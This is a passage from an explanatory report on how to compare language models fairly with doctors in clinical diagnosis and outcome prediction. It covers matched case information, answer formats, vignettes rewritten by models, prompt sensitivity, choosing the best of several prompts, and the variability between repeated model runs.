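Some omissions affect accuracy far more than others. When Bao and colleagues withheld two blood tests, lipase and amylase, their agent's accuracy in patients with an inflamed pancreas fell by 54 percentage points. Withholding the imaging reports or the routine blood tests made no difference in those patients. If a vignette for doctors left out the lipase result while the model's table included it, the study would mostly measure the effect of that omission. Before recruiting any clinicians, an evaluator can remove one item at a time, rerun the model and see which items need the most careful matching. Doctors may rely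 on different items, so a few should also try out the material.

The same agent's results suggest how much it helps to be able to request more information. Its coded diagnosis was correct in 59% of cases from the history alone, and in 87% after it had chosen and read examination findings, laboratory results and scans. A gap that large could separate two equally able contestants if one received only the history and the other could order tests. Giving both a single complete vignette avoids that inequality, but the comparison then no longer measures how well they choose tests, because somebody else has already chosen them. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports on a study in *JAMA Network Open* in which language models did well at naming the final diagnosis and worse at listing the possibilities. A test that provides the finished work-up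 and asks only for the final diagnosis therefore favours the models by testing the task they do better.

When a case includes a scan, a fair test can give both the model and the doctors the scan itself, or give both the radiology report. The report contains a radiologist's reading of the scan, so whoever receives it benefits from the radiologist's skill. If the doctors see the scan while the model reads the report, a lower score for the doctors may reflect their skill at reading scans more than their skill at prediction.

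The physical examination is harder to share. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in the syncope unit* (van Zanten, Boel and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with a specialist in fainting on 55 patients from three Dutch hospitals. The specialist took each patient's history, examined them and wrote a structured report without interpretation. GPT-5 received the report. Eighteen months later, three experts settled the final diagnosis without reference to the earlier ones. In the 54 patients with complete follow-up, the specialist was right in 67%. GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in 52% after the basic examination and 57% after further tests.

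Van Zanten and colleagues describe the information as identical. The written information was, but the specialist, unlike GPT-5, had also heard how each patient told the story, could ask more questions and could consult colleagues when unsure. GPT-5 did benefit from a specialist having decided what to ask the patient and what to write down. The study therefore compares a specialist at work with a model reading that specialist's notes. Giving only the reports to a second specialist would help to explain the ten-point gap. If the second specialist also scored about 57%, GPT-5 would be reading notes as well as an expert does, and the gap would probably come from the first specialist's direct contact with patients. A score near 67% would indicate that GPT-5 makes less accurate predictions from the notes than an expert does.

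### Time, fatigue and the form of the answer

An evaluator can't usefully give the model and the clinicians equal time. In Bao and colleagues' tests, an adapted version of MIRA took about a minute and a half per work-up, and their own agent took 2.2 seconds, which is far too little for a doctor. But an evaluator can control whether the doctors have enough time and whether they are tired.

Nori and colleagues set no time limit, and their doctors averaged 11.8 minutes per case. They also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible during the study period, which encouraged speed. The average doctor did 36 cases, or about seven hours of work on problems that the journal had picked for their difficulty. Doctors can tire over that many cases, which isn't a problem for a model that gets each case in a new conversation. The researchers shuffled the order for each doctor, so no case always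 came last. Shuffling doesn't reduce fatigue, but it lets an evaluator look for it by comparing early answers with late ones. If doctors get 25% right in their first ten cases and 15% in their last ten, some of the model's lead is due to the doctors' fatigue.

Under the normal-conditions standard, the test should include the time pressure that clinicians usually work under. A doctor on a night shift may have three minutes to make a forecast, so a model that does better outperforms the forecast patients actually get. But it would be a mistake to give doctors three minutes in a quiet office and describe the result as a measure of clinical judgement.

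The two sides should also give the same kind of answer. In the fainting study, the specialist named one diagnosis per patient, while GPT-5 could list up to six and got credit if the right one appeared anywhere. GPT-5 still scored lower despite this advantage. Van Zanten and colleagues also calculated a stricter score for GPT-5, with one point for including the right diagnosis and a deduction of 0.2 for each wrong one. A list of six that includes the right answer scores 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. GPT-5 averaged −0.03 after the basic examination and −0.01 after further tests. The specialist's single answers would average about 0.6 by the same rule, so the specialist's lead is much larger on this score than on the original one (67% against 57%).

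For a yes-or-no outcome such as death within 30 days, the simplest solution is to ask both the doctors and the model for a percentage and a decision. If the doctors give only a yes or no and the model gives only percentages, someone has to choose the cut-off above which the model's percentage counts as a yes. An evaluator who chooses it after seeing the outcomes can pick the value that makes the model look best, while the doctors' decisions are already fixed.

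### Vignettes written by a language model

Hospital databases consist largely of tables, and few doctors would agree to read hundreds of them. A language model can turn each table into a readable paragraph, as GPT-5 did for the study of emergency visits and unplanned admissions. The clinicians and the model being tested can then read the same text, but it may not suit both equally well.

Suppose an 81-year-old man has a respiratory rate of 28 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 91% and a blood lactate of 3.8. His chart has nursing entries at 1:10, 1:25 and 1:40 in the morning. A language model might write: "An 81-year-old man presents in moderate respiratory distress with signs of poor tissue perfusion." The model has added the judgement "moderate respiratory distress", which nobody at the bedside wrote. It has also left out the lactate value and the three nursing entries within half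 an hour, from which an experienced doctor might gather that the nurse was worried.

The rewritten sentence may also favour a language model because it resembles the textbook cases in the model's training text. If the same model writes the vignettes and later makes the predictions, a word such as "moderate" may already contain its estimate of how ill the patient is. The size of these effects is an open question. The accuracy of Bao and colleagues' agent moved by about two points at most when they changed the layout of the record, the wording or the order of the options. However, their agent isn't a chatbot, and they did not test how much the same changes affected doctors.

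Doctors and AI systems often asked the Gatekeeper for details that the published case didn't contain. At first it replied that the result was not available, which hinted that they were on the wrong track. Nori and colleagues then had it invent realistic results that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis. This is good evidence against leakage. But the invented results always fitted the case, whereas a real patient's tests sometimes contradict each other. The review did not measure whether this consistency helped the AI systems more than the doctors.

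An evaluator can test for such effects by giving each side both formats. The model reads every patient twice, once as the original chart and once as a vignette, in separate conversations. Doctors would remember a patient they had already seen, so the evaluator splits them into two groups. One group reads patients 1 to 50 as charts and 51 to 100 as vignettes, and the other group does the reverse. Suppose this produces the following accuracies:

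| | Original chart | Vignette |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 74% | 78% |
| Doctors | 73% | 66% |
| Model's lead | 1 point | 12 points |

A study that used only the vignettes would have reported a 12-point lead for the model, but 11 of those points came from the format. The rewriting raised the model's score by 4 points and lowered the doctors' by 7. The difference between the two leads has a margin of error about 1.4 times that of either lead alone, if the two are independent and equally precise, so measuring the effect of the format as precisely as one lead takes about twice as many patients.

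A study without the resources for this can take less demanding precautions. A short computer program can put each value into a fixed sentence ("Lactate was 3.8"), which reads awkwardly but adds no adjectives. If a language model writes the vignettes instead, it should be a different model from the one being tested, and someone who doesn't know the outcomes can check every statement against the chart and delete anything not found there.

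### What a paper test takes away from doctors

Critics argue that these comparisons remove doctors' usual advantages, such as seeing the patient, looking things up and asking a colleague. They can fairly say that such a test measures how well doctors do a task they rarely perform.

The MAI-DxO study also spared its doctors some of the usual burdens of clinical work. They dealt with one patient at a time, received each finding in clear language as soon as they asked, and never had to search through 40 pages of copied notes or take calls about other patients. On a real shift, some of them would have overlooked a result that the Gatekeeper supplied within seconds. Their 19.9% accuracy could therefore be higher than they would achieve on such cases alone on a ward, though it could also be lower than they would achieve with books and colleagues.

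These two arguments don't necessarily cancel out, because the advantages and the burdens may differ in size. Only one of them has been measured so far, the 14 points that doctors gained with textbooks and search. The model also avoids burdens it would face in a hospital, where it would have to work from charts with late results and contradictory notes, without a Gatekeeper to sort them. Some evidence suggests that language models can cope with real records. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises the other *Science* study of the year, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several tasks, including real emergency department cases. The emergency part covered 76 cases from a single hospital and tested second opinions, which can be given without having to treat the patient at the same time.

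To find out how the advantages and burdens balance, researchers have to run the comparison in a working hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that MAI-DxO's results come from a simulation that did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. To compare the two sides in their normal conditions, such a study would have to have doctors record their own diagnosis or forecast before they see the system's, so that their answers don't include its advice.

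## Wording the prompt and formatting the patient record

A doctor can read a hospital chart directly, but somebody has to turn it into text and write instructions before a language model can use it. Two evaluators can write very different prompts for the same patient. Depending on the model and the task, the choice between such prompts has made almost no difference to the results or has turned a clear loss into a clear win.

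### From a table of results to a prompt

Suppose a patient has had three rounds of blood tests.

| | First | Second | Third | Unit | Reference range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total protein | 73.2 | 68.7 | 64.3 | g/L | 60–83 |
| Urea | 5.44 | 6.5 | 5.1 | mmol/L | 1.8–7.1 |
| Lactate | 3.8 | not measured | 2.1 | mmol/L | 0.5–2.0 |

An evaluator could send the model only the numbers, or add the units and reference ranges. The evaluator could group the results by test, as in the table, or by round, and could write "not measured" for the missing lactate or repeat the earlier 3.8. The whole table could also be rewritten as a paragraph of prose. The evaluator then writes the instructions, which might assign a role ("You are an intensive-care physician"), state the outcome to predict and by when, give a few solved examples, and specify the form of the answer, such as one number between 0 and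 1.

The protein and urea values come from *Prompting Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Clinical Prediction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested several of these choices on GPT-4, a leading model at the time. GPT-4 predicted death in hospital for 217 patients with COVID-19 in Wuhan, 100 of whom died, and for 247 intensive-care patients in Boston, 31 of whom died. The researchers changed the prompt one step at a time, starting each step from the best version so far.

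| Prompt | AUROC, Wuhan | AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Results grouped by visit, gaps marked as missing | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Results grouped by test | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Gaps filled with the last known value | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Units and reference ranges added | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| One solved example added | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Two solved examples | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Three solved examples | 0.89 | 0.71 |

Leaving out units can cause a model to misinterpret lab results. When GPT-4 was given a patient's protein values without units, it compared them with a normal range in grams per decilitre (6.4 to 8.3) and concluded that the patient's protein had fallen below normal. But a protein value of 64.3 is normal in grams per litre.

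Some of the improvement came from GPT-4 answering more often. Without units or ranges, it gave no usable prediction for 70% of the Wuhan patients and 76% of the Boston patients. With both, those shares fell to 5% and 9%. The researchers had told GPT-4 to reply "I do not know" if it couldn't reach a reasonable conclusion, and they scored that reply as a risk of 0.50. A model that gives most patients the same risk can't rank those patients against one another, regardless of its medical knowledge.

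Filling the gaps helped a great deal in Wuhan and very little in Boston. It also makes a lactate of 3.8 copied from an earlier test look like a new measurement. Readers can't see that nobody repeated the test, which might mean that the staff weren't worried. This will mislead clinicians too if they read the same text, so an evaluator who fills gaps should say so in the record.

The wording of the question also needs checking. When Zhu and colleagues asked for death and readmission in a single prompt, AUROC in the Boston patients fell from 0.74 to 0.72 for death and from 0.69 to 0.64 for readmission. They also asked about death by discharge, by one month after it and by six months after it. The spread of predicted risks barely changed, although a patient's risk of having died can only grow with time. Before relying on a prompt with the words "within 30 days", an evaluator can ask the same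 model about 30 days and about a year. If the answers are the same, the model is probably ignoring the time limit.

### Formats and prompting strategies since 2025

Since GPT-4's gains from units and examples were reported, researchers have tested many newer models. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 language models with six types of trained clinical model on seven outcomes, including death in hospital and readmission within 30 days. The patients came from the intensive-care databases MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Each patient's record covered diagnoses, procedures, the drugs given in the first 24 hours and up to 115 vital signs and laboratory results.

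They tried five formats on four of the models: comma-separated rows, JSON (which labels every value), tables in the typesetting language LaTeX, fixed sentences with the values filled in, and a narrative. The best format depended on the model. OpenAI's o3-mini did best with comma-separated rows and worse with either kind of prose. Alibaba's Qwen3-235b did best with JSON, which beat the rows by up to 0.064. Google's Gemini-2-Flash did best with the narrative, with an average AUROC 0.051 higher than with the rows.

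A study that gives several language models the same format therefore favours some of them. The main comparison of all 15 models in REACT-LLM used the narrative format, which was one of the weaker formats for o3-mini.

The researchers also tried five prompting strategies on six models: asking the question directly, asking the model to reason step by step, asking it to reflect on its own answer, asking it to play a role, and giving it solved examples. Solved examples helped most often, but on MIMIC-III they improved the AUROC in only 18 of 42 comparisons (six models on seven outcomes).

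The largest gains were for readmission. Solved examples raised Gemini-2-Pro's AUROC by 0.077, from 0.48 to about 0.56, and step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-R1's by 0.091, from 0.43 to about 0.52. Both models had started slightly worse than guessing, and even with the improved prompts they scored below logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which reached 0.73.

No strategy made any language model outperform the trained models on any outcome, even though the researchers left the trained models at their default settings. For death in hospital, the best language model had an AUROC of 0.87 with the direct question, compared with 0.91 for the best trained model. Developers have since replaced most of these language models, so the gap may have changed.

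### Four prompts and one resident

In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested how prompt wording affected the recommendations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, and compared those recommendations with a doctor's judgement. They gave the models the patient's history and physical examination from real emergency department notes in San Francisco, and asked whether the patient should be admitted, needed a scan or X-ray, or needed antibiotics. They checked each answer against what had happened to the patient, so the test measured agreement with other doctors' decisions.

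For each question, the study sampled 10,000 visits, half where the answer was yes and half where it was no, and tested four prompts. Prompt A simply asked whether the patient should be admitted. Prompt B told the model to suggest admission only "if absolutely required". Prompt C removed the limit on answer length, and Prompt D added "Let's think step by step".

A resident, a doctor in specialist training, judged a balanced sample of 200 visits for each question. One way to compare the results on admission is to add sensitivity and specificity and subtract one. A perfect score is 1, and any rule that ignores the patient scores 0, such as admitting everyone (1 + 0 − 1 = 0).

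| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Prompt A | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5, Prompt B | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5, Prompt C | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5, Prompt D | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Prompt A | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4-turbo, Prompt C | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Resident | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

With Prompt A, GPT-3.5 recommended admission for 193 of the 200 patients, so it barely distinguished between them. A short addition to the instructions more than quadrupled its score. The change can't be luck, because GPT-3.5 scored 0.07 and 0.28 with the same two prompts on the 10,000 visits. The resident still did better than either model with any prompt.

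Depending on the prompt, the models recommended admission for between 75% and 97% of the patients, while the resident did so for about half. Because the models answered only yes or no, we can't tell how they would have done at the resident's admission rate, so we can't conclude that the resident was better at telling the two groups of patients apart.

The winner was less clear on the question about antibiotics. In 1,000 visits with the department's usual mix of patients, GPT-4-turbo was right 82% of the time with Prompt A and 83% with Prompt C, and the resident was right 78% of the time. But only 172 patients received antibiotics, so predicting that nobody would receive them would also have been right 83% of the time. Measured by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.47 with Prompt A, ahead of the resident's 0.39, and 0.38 with Prompt C, about level with the resident.

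Newer models' answers still depend on the prompt, but not all of these models lean towards yes. GPT-5.3 Instant leaned towards yes for patients with bleeding in the brain. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 72% across Kuo and colleagues' four prompts, and with the plainest prompt it scored 0.53 on the same measure. In a 2026 test on children with suspected appendicitis at a German hospital, GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.71, for a score of 0.51. Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards no for the same children, with a sensitivity of 0.58 and a specificity of 0.78, for a score of 0.36. These scores can't be ranked against the resident's 0.47 because the patients and questions were different.

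### The same facts in other words

The appendicitis test comes from Bateni and Abdolali (2026), in *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*. A small language model turned each child's table of findings into a first-person story. To find out whether order mattered, the researchers swapped the two halves of the underlying text, had the small model write the story again and repeated the test. These were the accuracies at the two hospitals:

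| | Regensburg, original | Regensburg, swapped | Düsseldorf, original | Düsseldorf, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| o3-pro | 75% | 51% | 72% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 58% | 70% | 76% |

After the swap, all three models did worse in Regensburg and better in Düsseldorf. This is partly because every model diagnosed appendicitis more often at both hospitals, and extra diagnoses are more often right where the disease is common. In Düsseldorf 76% of the children had appendicitis, compared with 43% in Regensburg. GPT-5.5's diagnoses rose from 103 to 124 of the 202 children in Regensburg and from 162 to 209 of the 301 in Düsseldorf. In Regensburg, GPT-5.5 also became worse at telling which children had appendicitis, with 23 more false alarms and two fewer real cases found.

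Order may not be the only cause, because the small model wrote each swapped story from scratch, which also changed the wording and sometimes introduced errors. When Bateni and Abdolali compared samples of the stories with the tables, about 3% of the facts they checked were missing, contradictory or otherwise altered. A cleaner test would reorder the sentences of a finished story without rewriting them.

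In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) took more care to keep the meaning fixed. They had a language model reword each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions in up to ten ways, and 1,761 rewordings remained after automated checks and a clinician's review. They read each tested model's answer directly from the probabilities it assigned to the options, so any change in the answer came from the wording rather than from random sampling.

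Across 16 small open models, between 7% and 17% of rewordings changed the answer. Rephrasing the question itself and replacing clinical terms with everyday ones were among the most disruptive changes. Spelling out abbreviations was much less disruptive. In one question set, LLaMA 3.1 8B, one of the steadiest models, changed its answer for 7% of the rewordings, but for 20% of the questions at least one rewording changed whether it was right. An average can therefore look stable even when rewording would change the answers for individual patients. These were exam questions, though, and the models were far smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

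Some newer systems are much less sensitive to wording and format. Bao and colleagues tested Decision2Care on the same 546 emergency admissions with 14 variants of its questions and records, and its diagnostic accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Putting the diagnosis codes in random order changed accuracy by +0.2 to +1.3 points, and rewording all the instructions in three different ways changed it by −1.9 to 0 points. Turning the labelled fields into a single text note lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and reversing the order of the fields lowered it by 1.7.

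After Bao and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, only one of the 14 changes had a statistically significant effect. Removing both the reference ranges and the flags that mark laboratory results as abnormal lowered the score by 2.1 points, while removing only the ranges lowered it by 0.2. This is consistent with the 2024 findings for GPT-4, although context for the numbers made a much larger difference there.

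Decision2Care may have been so stable because it chooses from listed options instead of writing text, and because it can request further findings. It also answers more than 200 small questions per patient, so an error caused by the wording of one question may not affect the diagnosis. It may also have helped that many of its patients had conditions, such as appendicitis, that it almost always recognised. A general-purpose model that has to give one risk of death from one block of text has none of these advantages. Other systems therefore still need the test, even though Decision2Care was stable.

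### The best of ten prompts

Evaluators usually try more than one prompt. If they try them all on the final test cases and report only the best, the reported score will on average be too high, even if every prompt is equally good.

A prompt's score can differ from its true accuracy because the sample happens to contain easy or hard patients. This raises or lowers all the prompts' scores together, so it doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. The rest of the error is specific to each prompt. A prompt may happen to do well or badly on a few of the patients in the sample, and its score can also vary between identical runs.

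Suppose this prompt-specific error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, as expected in a sample of 200 patients when any two of the prompts differ on 32 patients, with one right and the other wrong. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above zero. The highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts will then look, on average, about 3 percentage points better than it is (1.54 × 2).

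| Equally good prompts tried | Average overstatement of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Overstating the model's accuracy by three percentage points can change the result of a comparison. Suppose the test has 200 patients, the model's true accuracy is about 75% with every prompt, and the doctors' is about 77%. The best of ten prompts will score about 78%, and the evaluator will wrongly conclude that the model did better. Testing 800 patients would halve the overstatement. Choosing the best prompt is also unfair because it compares the model's highest score with the doctors' average. Readers would not accept a study that tested ten doctors and compared only the highest scorer with the model's average.

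In their 2024 study of GPT-4, Zhu and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of solved examples in the prompt using the test patients themselves. They tried zero to three examples and used the number that scored best for each group of patients in their final comparison, which was two for Wuhan and one for Boston. The Boston group had only 31 deaths, so each AUROC there has a standard error of about 0.05, and the lead of one example over two (0.74 against 0.72) could easily be luck. The choice didn't change which model won, but the headline figures probably overstate GPT-4's lead. Even with three examples, GPT-4 beat the trained models, which had each learned from only ten patients and reached at most 0.85 in Wuhan and 0.57 in Boston.

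Evaluators can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on patients who aren't part of the test. An evaluator with 400 patients might set aside 100 for development, try all ten prompts on them and pick one. The evaluator then freezes that prompt and the model version and runs them on the other 300. Any solved examples in the prompt must also come from outside the test set. In the invented case above, the chosen prompt would score about 75% on the new patients, and the false win would disappear. If some prompts really are better than others, choosing among them will still improve performance, and the test score won't exaggerate the improvement.

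The evaluator should also run the other nine prompts on the 300 test patients and publish all ten scores, with the frozen prompt marked. If the doctors score 77% and the ten prompts range from 74% to 76%, the result doesn't depend much on wording. If the prompts range from 60% to 80%, a hospital that writes its own prompt can't expect to get the published result. Williams and colleagues published the full results for all four of their prompts, so readers can see how much the comparison with the resident depended on the wording.

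### Prompts that undersell the model

Too little work on the prompt produces the opposite error and makes the language model look worse than it is. In the Wuhan patients, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had an AUROC of 0.62, against 0.85 for the best model trained on ten patients. A team that stopped there would have reported that GPT-4 was barely better than guessing and lost by 23 points. When the prompt included units, reference ranges and two examples, and missing values were filled in, GPT-4 won by 9 points. A lucky choice of examples might have added a few points, but it can't account for a swing of 32.

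An evaluator has little reason to improve the prompt if they expect the model to lose, and little reason to stop improving it if they expect the model to win. Signs of a careless prompt include a large share of missing or unusable answers, laboratory values without units, and the same answer for nearly every patient, as when GPT-3.5 recommended admitting 193 of 200. When any of these appear, a loss is stronger evidence of a poor prompt than of a poor model.

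How much work to put into the prompt depends on the study's purpose. A claim about how ordinary users would fare is best tested with a plain prompt that a busy doctor might type. A claim that the model can't do the task requires a serious attempt to make it succeed. In both cases, the evaluator can set the number of prompts in advance and improve them on the development patients for as long as the plan allows.

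### Instructions, practice and feedback for the people

For every improvement to the prompt, an evaluator could prepare the clinicians in a similar way. If the model gets reference ranges, an example of a good answer and a warning against unnecessary admissions, but the doctors get only one sentence of instructions, the comparison is unfair because the model is better prepared.

Williams and colleagues gave the resident the same text as in Prompt A, so the comparison with that prompt was matched. Prompt B told the models to recommend admission if absolutely required, but the resident didn't receive this instruction, so that comparison was unmatched. The added phrase raised GPT-3.5's specificity from 0.07 to 0.33. It might have made the resident more selective too, but measuring that effect would require giving the resident Prompt B.

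In a 2023 comparison at Stanford, Strong and colleagues tested GPT-4 against first- and second-year medical students on written questions from the school's clinical reasoning examinations. GPT-4 scored about four points higher on average, but the researchers had reworded some of the questions for it. Rewording can be harmless, as when it replaces a reference to a picture that the model can't see. It can also make a vague question precise, which would have helped the students too. Because the lead was only about four points, even a small benefit from the new wording could matter.

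Also testing the model on the original questions, and giving half of the students the reworded ones, would have settled the point. The students had help too, since they had prepared for the examination. The result is now mainly of historical interest because later models have outscored practising physicians on reasoning tasks, but any new study that edits questions for the model faces the same problem.

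In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) compared seven language models with 137 physicians who had answered a survey in 2017 about which preventive services to discuss with a patient. The models received the same questions as the physicians, with the same wording and order. The researchers told the models to apply the guidelines in force in May 2017 so that they couldn't benefit from later advice. They also tried writing the instructions as one paragraph, as bullet points and as a mixture of the two, and got similar results with all three. The task was to set priorities rather than predict an outcome, but the same method would work for a forecast.

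Solved examples and prompt development are harder to match, because they give the model the equivalent of practice with feedback. While trying ten prompts on 100 development patients, the evaluator learns how common the outcome is and which mistakes the model tends to make, and adjusts the instructions accordingly. A doctor who begins with the first test patient has had no such practice. The evaluator can let each doctor practice on 20 of the development patients, revealing the outcome after each answer, which takes an hour at three minutes per patient.

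Feedback probably matters most when the answer is a percentage, since few doctors routinely write down numerical risks. Suppose a doctor gives the 20 practice patients an average risk of 30%, and two of them die. After seeing that these estimates were too high, the doctor can give lower ones in the test. Without the practice round, the same doctor could rank the test patients well and still look badly calibrated. Twenty patients are too few to teach much medicine, so a better score afterwards would mostly reflect familiarity with the task.

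A hospital that wants to compare a model and its doctors under normal working conditions has less reason to train the doctors for the test. In daily use, the hospital would run the model with a carefully developed prompt, while its doctors would make forecasts without practice rounds. Testing them this way can be fair, as long as the prompt was developed on patients outside the test.

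## Repeating the model's runs

Even with a frozen prompt, a language model may predict in one run that a patient will survive and in the next that the same patient will die.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

One reason answers differ between runs is sampling, the partly random selection of text fragments. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for a patient and "no" 0.4 may answer yes in about six runs out of ten. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the more probable fragments. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable one, so in theory this patient gets a yes every time.

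Answers can vary even at temperature zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes this to rounding. A computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then adds 0.3 gets 0.6000000000000001, but if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first, it gets 0.6. A provider's server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises an analysis by researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who argue that this is often why users see different answers. When two fragments are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything it writes afterwards.

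An evaluator who runs a model on their own computer can sometimes avoid variation between runs. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two small models this way and got identical output each time at temperature zero.

However, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can increase the variance that repetition can't remove. At temperature zero, a patient whose correct answer has a probability of 0.4 always gets a wrong answer, and a patient with 0.6 always gets a right one. In Miller's example, where the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, temperature zero triples that variance from 1/12 to 1/4.

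Many newer models limit which settings evaluators can choose. Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and Zambrano Chaves and colleagues note that some of them, including GPT-5.6-Sol, don't let users set the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject requests that set the temperature, and users of Claude Opus 5.5 choose a level of effort but can't switch reasoning off.

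The default effort can change too. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered it from high to medium in Claude Code, its programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that some subscribers to other Claude apps couldn't change the default. The API, through which software sends requests to the model, was unaffected. Two evaluators who used the same model in the same week may therefore have tested different settings if one used an app and the other used the API.

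Providers also replace whole models. Lehmann, Vychopen and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-based prediction of short-term survival following decompressive hemicraniectomy*, could not use GPT-4 in their last experiment because OpenAI had replaced it. Researchers should therefore record the exact model version, the date of each run, whether they used an app or the API, and every setting they could control. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) reports that its archive lacks the model snapshots, sampling settings and run times. Such gaps are common. Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, reviewed 31 studies of cancer-treatment recommendations. Only three fully reported settings such as temperature, and only nine tested whether repeating a query gave the same answer.

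### Stable totals and changing patients

Lehmann and colleagues studied 100 patients who had part of the skull removed to relieve pressure after a very large stroke. Twenty-six of them died in hospital. The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4 Omni, released in 2023 and 2024, whether each patient would survive the hospital stay. They asked three times per patient, both with and without a treatment guideline and trial results in the prompt. Depending on the model and prompt, the three answers were not all the same for 18% to 30% of the patients.

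The share of patients with any disagreement between runs rises with the number of runs. If a model answers yes in 70% of runs, the chance of at least one disagreement is 63% with three runs (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³) and 83% with five. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that differ, which on average doesn't depend on the number of runs. When three yes-or-no answers disagree, two of the three pairs differ, so Lehmann and colleagues' figures correspond to 12% to 20% of pairs.

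*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, September 2026) shows how little such changes can affect the total. The study tested Doctorina, a commercial system that coordinates several OpenAI models to question and advise patients. Several of the study's authors work for the company behind it. Doctorina and eight physicians held text consultations in Polish with invented patients played by another language model. Doctorina attempted all 150 cases, and each physician did 30. An answer was correct if it matched the diagnosis the case's writers had intended, so this was not a test of prediction.

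Doctorina diagnosed 82.0% of the 150 cases correctly in the main run, against 57.0% for the physicians, a lead of 25.0 points. In a second run the lead was 23.7 points. Doctorina's total fell by only two cases, but 22 cases changed between right and wrong, with 12 right only in the first run and 10 right only in the second. The other 128 cases had the same result in both runs, not many more than the 121 in which Doctorina's first run had the same result as a different model, Kimi K3.

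Technical failures account for five of the 22 changes. Others may come from the people who graded the answers. The study kept only one rating per answer, so readers can't tell a change in the model from a change in the grading.

Overall scores usually vary even less between runs when the sample is larger. In Bao and colleagues' test on 546 emergency admissions, the accuracy of Decision2Care and three versions of a language-model agent had standard deviations of only 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points across five runs. Accuracy varied much more within small groups of patients. Of the seven patients with a particular type of bleeding around the brain, the agent based on GPT-OSS-120B got one right in its worst run and three in its best (14% to 43%). A claim about a single disease may therefore need more runs than a claim about the whole sample.

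Numerical forecasts behave similarly. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues ran Survprompt, their method for asking a language model how long cancer patients will live, three times. Across the runs, the standard deviation of a patient's predicted survival time averaged 0.23 years, or almost three months, which is small compared with the average error of more than two years in lung cancer. The c-index, the counterpart of the AUROC for survival times, had a standard deviation of at most 0.006 for each type of cancer.

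Totals aren't always this steady. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested how well models support clinical claims with exact quotations. In three runs with the same settings, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7. Each run also produced a different set of claims to score, which doesn't happen when the model makes one forecast for each patient on a fixed list.

Repeating the runs can reveal that a model is unstable, but evaluators need the outcomes to judge its accuracy, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. When Lehmann and colleagues asked whether patients would recover to a given level of function, the models answered no 87% to 100% of the time, and none of these forecasts was significantly related to what happened. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) likewise found that small models could be consistently wrong about clinical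 questions.

### How many runs are enough

The noise that comes from running the model can be calculated separately from the noise that comes from the choice of patients. Miller's formula for the variance of an average score due to run noise is

*σ*² / (*n* × *K*),

where *σ*² is the average variance of one patient's score between runs, *n* is the number of patients and *K* is the number of runs. If a model is right about a patient in a share *p* of runs, the variance for that patient is *p*(1 − *p*). It is zero for a patient the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and highest, at 0.25, for a patient it gets right half the time.

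Suppose a test has 200 patients. The model always gets 140 right, always gets 20 wrong and gets the other 40 right in half of its runs. Its expected accuracy is 80%, and *σ*² is 40 × 0.25 / 200 = 0.05. With one run, the standard error from run noise is √(0.05/200), or 1.58 percentage points. The patients also differ in how often the model gets them right, with a variance of 0.11. The standard error from this variation is √(0.11/200), or 2.35 points, no matter how many times the model runs.

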